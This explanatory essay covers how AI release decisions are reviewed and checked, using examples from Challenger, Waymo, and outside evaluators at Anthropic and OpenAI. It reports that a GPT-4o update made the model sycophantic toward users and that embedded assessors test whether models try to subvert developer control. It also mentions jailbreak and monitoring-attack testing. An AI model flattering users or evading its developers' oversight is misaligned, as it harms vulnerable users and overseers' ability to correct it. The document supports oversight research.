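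Whether reviewers hear more than one side also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Participants' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate in which two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer and participants could question it. In the best arrangement, which combined several people's judgments by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

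A launch meeting where only the team that built the model presents is like the version with one adviser. On this evidence, OpenAI's requirement of dissent reports for its training runs is a better arrangement, provided the writers have enough time and information to build a real opposing case. However, the participants were not experts, and about a third of the answers were wrong even in the best result.

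### Weighting experts by their record

Another option is to give more weight to people whose earlier judgments were accurate. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this, which engineers and scientists have used to estimate risks they cannot measure directly. Each expert first answers questions to which the organisers know the answers, giving a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

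The method scores experts on calibration, meaning whether the true values fall inside their ranges as often as they should, and on how narrow the ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight on the questions nobody can answer yet. A badly calibrated expert can get no weight. An expert whose ranges contain only four of ten true values is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts.

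Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 studies. They set the weights with some of the known questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration with narrowness. But its advantage came from narrower ranges, and its calibration was somewhat worse. Giving up calibration for narrower ranges is a bad choice for a release decision if those ranges leave out a disastrous outcome.

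Release decisions also differ from these estimation tasks because people's jobs can depend on them, as they did not on guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower. The organisers of that task could look up the answer, but a company may never find out whether it accepted a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, because usually no catastrophe happens in either case. Reviewers also start with mostly the same information, while the members of a crowd each know different things.

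Some parts of a release decision are much closer to an estimation task. Before each launch, reviewers could predict how many serious misbehaviour flags the model will produce per million sessions, or how many hours testers will need to find a jailbreak. The company would know the answers within weeks, and over several releases it would learn whose estimates to trust. Accurate forecasts of frequent problems would still be only weak evidence of good judgment about a catastrophe.

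### Who recommends, decides and objects

The internal procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic include several reviewers, but most of them work for the company.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the case | Staff who write reports on capabilities and safeguards | Internal experts who draft the risk report |
| Advising | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, and usually trusted outsiders |
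| Deciding | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Overseeing | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Objecting from below | Staff reports under a company policy on raising concerns | Anonymous or named staff reports |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from different departments. Their backgrounds may help them notice different problems, but they share an employer. The group also approves the descriptions of how severe harm could occur. If these leave out a danger, the tests, the safeguards and the group's recommendation probably won't cover it either.

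Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an especially broad job. The officer approves risk reports, proposes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic partly offsets this concentration of duties by letting staff report to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. The policy also protects people from retaliation for reporting.

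The board and the trust receive a risk report, along with the internal feedback, only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, unless the report relies heavily on the marginal argument about rivals. They can still ask questions, and the trust can request an outside review, but they are examining a decision that has already been made.

Anthropic also gives the full report to at least 200 employees. This may be one of its more useful checks, because some of these people will know about problems that the report's writers do not. But they can act on what they know only if they feel able to object. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it judged the risks correctly.

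### Challenger: asking engineers to prove danger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster had three such joints, each sealed by a rubber O-ring with a second as backup.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch. The forecast was around freezing, while the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and an unusual amount of soot had got past the seals on that flight. The engineers also knew that cold rubber springs back slowly. In a launch, the seal had to work in a fraction of a second. In a laboratory test at 75°F, a compressed seal lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds when the gap widened. At 50°F, it had still not regained contact when they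 stopped the test after ten minutes.

NASA managers on the conference call challenged this advice, pointing out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so cold did not seem to explain the problem. One asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. After the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

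Boisjoly later told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally, they had to show that it was safe. The evidence was incomplete, so whoever had the burden of proof was likely to lose. The silence at the end of the call was also very weak evidence of agreement, since the engineers had just watched their managers overrule them.

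The engineers could have made a stronger case with the available data. According to the commission, the participants had considered only the seven flights with damaged seals, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The 16 flights without damage had all launched at 66°F or above. All four launches below 66°F had damaged seals, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 250.

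Three statisticians later worked out what the records could have told NASA. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a curve to the results of those 23 launches. If p is the probability of heat damage to a main seal and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their equation is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = 5.085 − 0.1156t

At 31°F, this gives about an 82% chance of damage to each of the six main seals. Damage did not always lead to disaster, so they also estimated how often gas would get past both a main seal and its backup. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at at least 13% at 31°F and at least about 2% at 60°F.

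The 13% figure is uncertain because the curve extends 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch and the statisticians already knew which part had failed. But NASA did not need a precise estimate to see that it should wait for warmer weather. Even a 3% risk of losing the crew would have been too high to accept just to avoid a short delay.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how NASA and Thiokol came to accept damaged seals. The design did not allow for any damage, but engineers found some after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They investigated, decided the seals still had enough margin, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. They did the same after later flights, including some with worse damage. In 1985, after a main seal had burned through and its backup had been damaged, NASA placed a formal restriction on launches. It then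 waived the restriction for every flight up to Challenger.

Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". She argues that the managers followed NASA's procedures at each step and did not knowingly break the rules to meet a schedule. Each successful flight made damage seem more normal. The procedures also gave more weight to numbers than to the engineers' observations about soot and their general worry about the cold.

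A staged rollout could fail in the same way. If a model almost causes serious damage in one stage and the developer records the stage as a success, the next near miss will seem less alarming. Deciding in advance which near misses will stop the rollout makes this failure less likely, but only if nobody can keep waiving the rule as NASA did.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered them and supported their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

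OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none reported sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. The company released the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

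Two of the signals OpenAI relied on, user ratings and the user trial, both measured what people liked. OpenAI had changed the training to make more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the influences that kept sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in a user trial, so the good result was hardly independent evidence that the training change was safe. The testers' unease was vaguer, but it came from a different source.

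On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it hosted the model, but the update had already reached most ChatGPT users.

OpenAI then changed its launch rule so that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can block a release, even if the company cannot measure them precisely and the user trial looks good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to build tests for sycophancy, and to let some users try new versions before launch.

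The new rule corrects the mistake, but it does not specify how much unease should stop a launch. Testers will sometimes be wrong, and a company that stopped every time one of them felt uncomfortable would release very little. OpenAI could make the rule more precise by recording each tester's concerns before launch and checking later which ones were justified. Cooke's method relies on this kind of record.

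### Whether the person deciding understands

The presidential commission found that the senior NASA officials who gave final approval to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol had initially advised against it, or how much trouble the seals had recently caused. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking for such gaps in knowledge by requiring evidence of the decision-maker's understanding.

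One argument is that a good safety case used to be reasonable proof that the people who wrote it understood the system. This is less true now that companies have less time for review and AI can produce documents that seem coherent without anyone at the company understanding them. A decision-maker could sign a well-written system card without knowing what would make its conclusion false.

Under their method, the decision-maker must understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the company has framed the decision that way. Examining the framing could have helped on the night before Challenger's launch, when someone might have asked why Thiokol was expected to prove that launching was dangerous.

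A document called an Understanding Basis explains why the organisation's knowledge is sufficient. It has to show that its argument is consistent, is supported by facts, and either fits with outside knowledge or explains why it does not. It must also list the argument's simplifications and show that they are "true enough" for the decision. For example, the assumption that attackers work alone could be true enough for a writing assistant but not for a model that can break into power stations.

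The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to make this decision. The evidence is that the person can explain each of the four subjects, reason about it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it, and revise their view when new evidence arrives. The person also lists what they do not understand and states whether it matters.

For the release to 200 vetted organisations described earlier, an examiner could ask the decision-maker what would happen to the risk if monitoring stopped working. Someone who understood the argument would say that the risk could rise about 200-fold, far above the limit, while someone who had only read the summary might say that the other safeguards would make up for the lost monitoring.

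Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working near people. They also applied it to the argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They report that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change both the system and the safety argument. But they played the roles themselves, and nobody has yet taken the tests they designed for the decision-maker. The trial shows that people can apply the method, but not that it improves decisions.

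The method can also fail if an executive studies for the questions as if for an exam, or understands the risks well and accepts them anyway. It would have helped Challenger's senior officials, who lacked information, more than the managers on the call, who had heard the warning.

### Reviewing with AI help

Companies increasingly use AI to write and check safety research, so they need to know how good its judgment is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on the related task of choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

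Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience reviewed 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal individually, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. This made it possible to check whether one pair's discussion brought its members' scores closer to the other pair's, even though the pairs had not spoken to each other.

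Baig and colleagues found that discussion did not make researchers from different pairs more likely to agree on which proposal was better. They agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, about as often as coin tosses would. But when a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% afterwards. Averaging the two partners' initial scores did not help. The nine-point gain among confident judgments comes from only about 60 comparisons, so some of it may be luck. If it is real, discussion mainly helped researchers recognise which of their judgments were reliable.

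In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems quickly. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views about what makes research valuable. An hour of discussion is unlikely to settle those differences.

For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and every other model was close to chance. Some models' answers also changed substantially when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

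A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web or discuss their answers. This is a good reason not to treat 77% as the limit of expert judgment or 60% as the limit of what AI can do. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Choosing a promising research project differs from deciding whether a model is safe to release, although both require judgments that nobody can quickly check.

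The result is still a reason not to count an AI reviewer's approval as another expert vote. Asking more copies of the same model is unlikely to help much, because they probably share most of their errors. Carro and colleagues found that adding more AI judges to a panel did not significantly improve accuracy. When the panel's members were alike, minority judges with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels with more varied members, so a company that wants several AI opinions should at least use different models.

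AI models may be more useful for finding the simpler causes of disagreement, such as a misread passage or a missing reference. TASTE did not test this, but a person can check such a finding by opening the source. If human reviewers record their verdicts before reading the AI's comments, the company can see whether those comments corrected a mistake or persuaded someone to abandon a good objection.

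## Outside evaluators and governments in the decision

A company's own reviewers answer to the people whose decision they review. Outsiders don't, but their influence depends on which of four roles they have. A tester tries the model and reports what it does. A reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the company's argument that the model is safe. An auditor checks whether the company followed its own policy or the law. A veto holder must consent before the release can go ahead.

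A company could truthfully say that "independent experts assessed this model" after any of the first three, even though none of those experts could have stopped the release.

### Testing before release

Two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models before release. Both depend on companies agreeing to give them access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with both governments' institutes and with private testers such as METR and Apollo Research. It also said outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Early access is valuable because a company has little time to fix a problem found days before a launch.

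Companies can still release a model after a worrying result. Anthropic launched Fable 5 even though AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version comes too late for some of the worst risks, including incidents during development such as the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use.

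Some outside evaluators have begun testing AI companies' safeguards directly. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody could determine by testing a finished model. This mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at twice the normal rate of progress.

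METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it reviewed the company's evidence and reasoning without testing the models.

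METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, and not everyone on its team agreed with the conclusion.

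Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

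METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but said this was very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight, since a person can write code 12 times faster and still have to wait for a training run.

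Inside access clearly improved the estimate. METR could see scores for models that Anthropic had never released, and when most staff got those models. Brinsa reports that these models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. Someone who watched only public launches would have had weaker evidence, and later.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

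Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a legitimate safety concern if faster progress is itself dangerous. A company protecting a commercial advantage would also say this, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

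METR could still compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

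The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public sentence was defensible as a statement about the central estimate but misleading about how close Anthropic was to its own threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could have found this problem, which is a strong reason to let reviewers see the private one.

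METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed with how the company had described its progress. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had also criticized a staff survey about using Anthropic's models, which the company's February risk report partly relied on. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

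Anthropic's policy provides for this kind of review but does not let a reviewer stop a release, and this review came too late to stop one anyway. METR published it on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but it is unclear whether METR's work affected that statement.

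### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside an AI company for weeks or months. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to be embedded in the leading labs. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised his company's evaluators "employee-like access". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

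OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR planned to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and to assess its monitoring.

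Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, by contrast has OpenAI's researchers as its main audience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

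Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read safety case documents and many records of past training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it and must approve each member of the team. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

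If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that are only in internal use. This last restriction withholds the results outsiders most need, because they can already test the released models. The committee, which oversees OpenAI's release decisions, will get the full version, so it can act on findings that the public never sees.

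An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a junior employee's mistake, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an accurate but embarrassing remark. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

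Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that the company's safety argument is weak, since publishing that would not help attackers.

Critics soon objected that these terms fell short of Altman's promise, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She said employees help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments,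 that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo can't check one of the claims it planned to, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because records from part of a training run contain almost no evidence about that. But Apollo had kept the right to describe its limits in public, so outsiders learned of the dispute within three weeks instead of reading a reassuring report months later.

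### What law and agreement require before release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As passed in 2025, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and describes any part outside evaluators played. Developers do not have to use outside evaluators, and no official has to approve the release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

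The European Union's code of practice requires more of the developers who sign it. They must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the European market. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI uses a single framework to meet both the code and the California law.

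Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. Under the version adopted in 2024, the European Commission can, from August 2026, order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company does not need the Commission's consent to launch a model, and the Commission would usually intervene after release.

The US government has mostly relied on cooperation. A 2026 executive order invites companies to submit models for testing, but they can decline. On 29 September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as one way to meet these commitments.

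On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

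California's legislature has also tried to create a profession of AI assessors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer backed two bills that the legislature had passed by 9 September. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create rules for AI auditors, including on their independence.

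| Arrangement | Role | Access | Time | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Testing | Models, by agreement | Varies; sometimes brief | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Reviewing reasoning | Internal data, staff and the private risk report | 11 weeks | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Reviewing and testing | Selected models and training records; scope in dispute | 4 months | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Reviewing and testing | A handful of models, internal tests and safety cases | 6 weeks | No |
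| Outside check of Anthropic's procedures | Auditing | Whether staff followed the main procedures | About once a year | No |
| Auditors under the accord | Auditing | Not yet public | Companies to hire them by 31 December 2026 | No such power announced |
| European Commission | Enforcing the law | Developers' model reports | No approval period | It can restrict or recall a model |
| US Commerce Department | Veto, through export controls | Its own evaluation | No fixed period | Yes, as with Fable 5 in June 2026 |

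The only outsider known to have taken a frontier model off the market used export controls, a power Congress did not design for judging AI safety. None of the people who had studied a company's evidence in depth had the power to do that.

### Whether an outsider should hold a veto

The main argument for a veto is that companies have a conflict of interest. Lehane, who works for one of them, writes that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and wants democratically accountable standards and independent verification instead. He calls for mandatory federal rules and shared safety standards on when development should slow or stop. Amodei also wants binding limits.

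Shared standards would also help with competition, because a veto covering every leading developer would hold them all to the same limit. Even a good assessment may have no effect if evaluators have no power over decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development.

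Opponents of outside review worry about delay, as OpenAI did over the government-approved preview of GPT-5.6. METR's review at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and the six people who examined DeepMind's safety case took three months. Adding 11 weeks to the end of every project would be a heavy burden for companies that release models every few weeks, but a much lighter one if reviewers worked alongside developers from the start, as embedded assessors can.

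There are also few people who can do the work. Suppose five companies each release a model every six weeks, and each model needs a review like METR's. About nine reviews would be running at any time, occupying around 23 people full time to assess one kind of risk. Covering four or five kinds would take about 100 people. That is a lot for a small field, but paying them would cost little compared with the companies' budgets, so money could solve much of the problem within a few years. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In the meantime, a regulator without enough experts might hand the work back to the developer, as aviation regulators did with Boeing.

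Outside reviewers also become targets for anyone who wants a company's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information, but a body with a veto would need access to much more.

The most serious objection to a government veto is political discretion, and the Fable 5 case supports it. Officials forced a worldwide shutdown without publishing a standard that the model had failed. A permanent veto without a published standard would let a government punish a company it disliked or approve a dangerous model from one it favoured. Westover similarly worries that auditors would give in to pressure.

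These objections are strongest against a veto based on one official's general judgment of whether a model is safe. A narrower power would let reviewers delay a release only until the company supplies evidence specified in advance, with a deadline for the reviewers and a right of appeal. METR's assessment of the evidence in Anthropic's February report shows that outsiders can already judge a company's evidence.

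## Driverless cars and their operating record

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can already hold back one high-stakes AI system, the driverless car, until its developer supplies evidence specified in advance. The DMV issues a permit for each stage of deployment and can restrict or suspend that permit. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the longest record under such rules. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, and publishes how often they crashed.

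### How far a fleet has to drive

In a 2016 report for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked whether test driving alone could show that driverless cars were safe. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also quotes the 275 million figure from their work.

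A good car could easily fail this test. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so a car exactly as safe as they are has a 5% chance of completing it without a death, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance.

Injury rates can be estimated sooner than death rates because injuries are more common. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet could show that its rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. In practice, a large fleet will injure some people, and its rate has to be estimated from the crashes it has. If it has 100 injury crashes, the true average for that mileage is probably between 81 and 122, while four fatal crashes would be consistent with a true average from 1 to 10. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare, deadly mistake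 at high speed.

In an email discussion, Derek Jones complained that the RAND report made simplistic assumptions and then plugged numbers into a basic formula. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. The calculation does assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, which is unrealistic for a company that keeps updating its software and moving into new cities.

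### California's permits

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three stages. A company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver who can take over, then tests them without one, and finally applies to run a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case covering the hardware, software and operations.

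Driving 50,000 miles can reveal a bad system, but it isn't enough to show that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A car that had injury crashes five times as often would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

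To charge fares, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which can take much longer than a software update. The DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, and Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026. The CPUC (2026) approved the application on 14 August.

Under the new rules, the DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. This lets the DMV respond to a problem on one type of road without shutting down the whole service.

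### How Waymo decides it is ready

Waymo reviews its cars' readiness before it enters a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases a software update that affects safety, according to its paper *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the 12 criteria it uses. For one, Waymo combines real crashes, simulated crashes and near misses to predict how often the new version will crash per million miles, at each level of severity, and compares that rate with human drivers' rate. For another, it simulates emergencies that other road users cause and compares the car with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road. Other criteria cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

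Waymo's Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins. The specialist responsible for each method later writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the board decides.

As part of approval, the board also decides which conditions the cars may drive in, including how dense the fog can be, and how quickly the new version spreads through the fleet. It caps the total miles and divides them among cities, so a city with less familiar weather can get fewer. After launch, staff check whether the cars perform as predicted and can suspend all or part of the service.

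The mileage cap is useful for AI developers because it limits total exposure directly. But in its paper, Waymo leaves out the numerical targets and says that no criterion formally takes priority over the others, so an outsider can't tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch. Everyone who decides on a launch works for Waymo, although a separate team writes the safety case and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

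### The crash record so far

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and total miles driven, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
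|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact.

Earlier results were similar. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.14 million miles, but Waymo had only about three such crashes in that distance. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's staff wrote both studies, but other researchers can check the crash counts because they come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

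One objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat than a benchmark of careful drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive. This is a good reply if the question is whether the cars make a city safer. But a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a professional driver would need a comparison with professional drivers, and Waymo says there is no public data for that.

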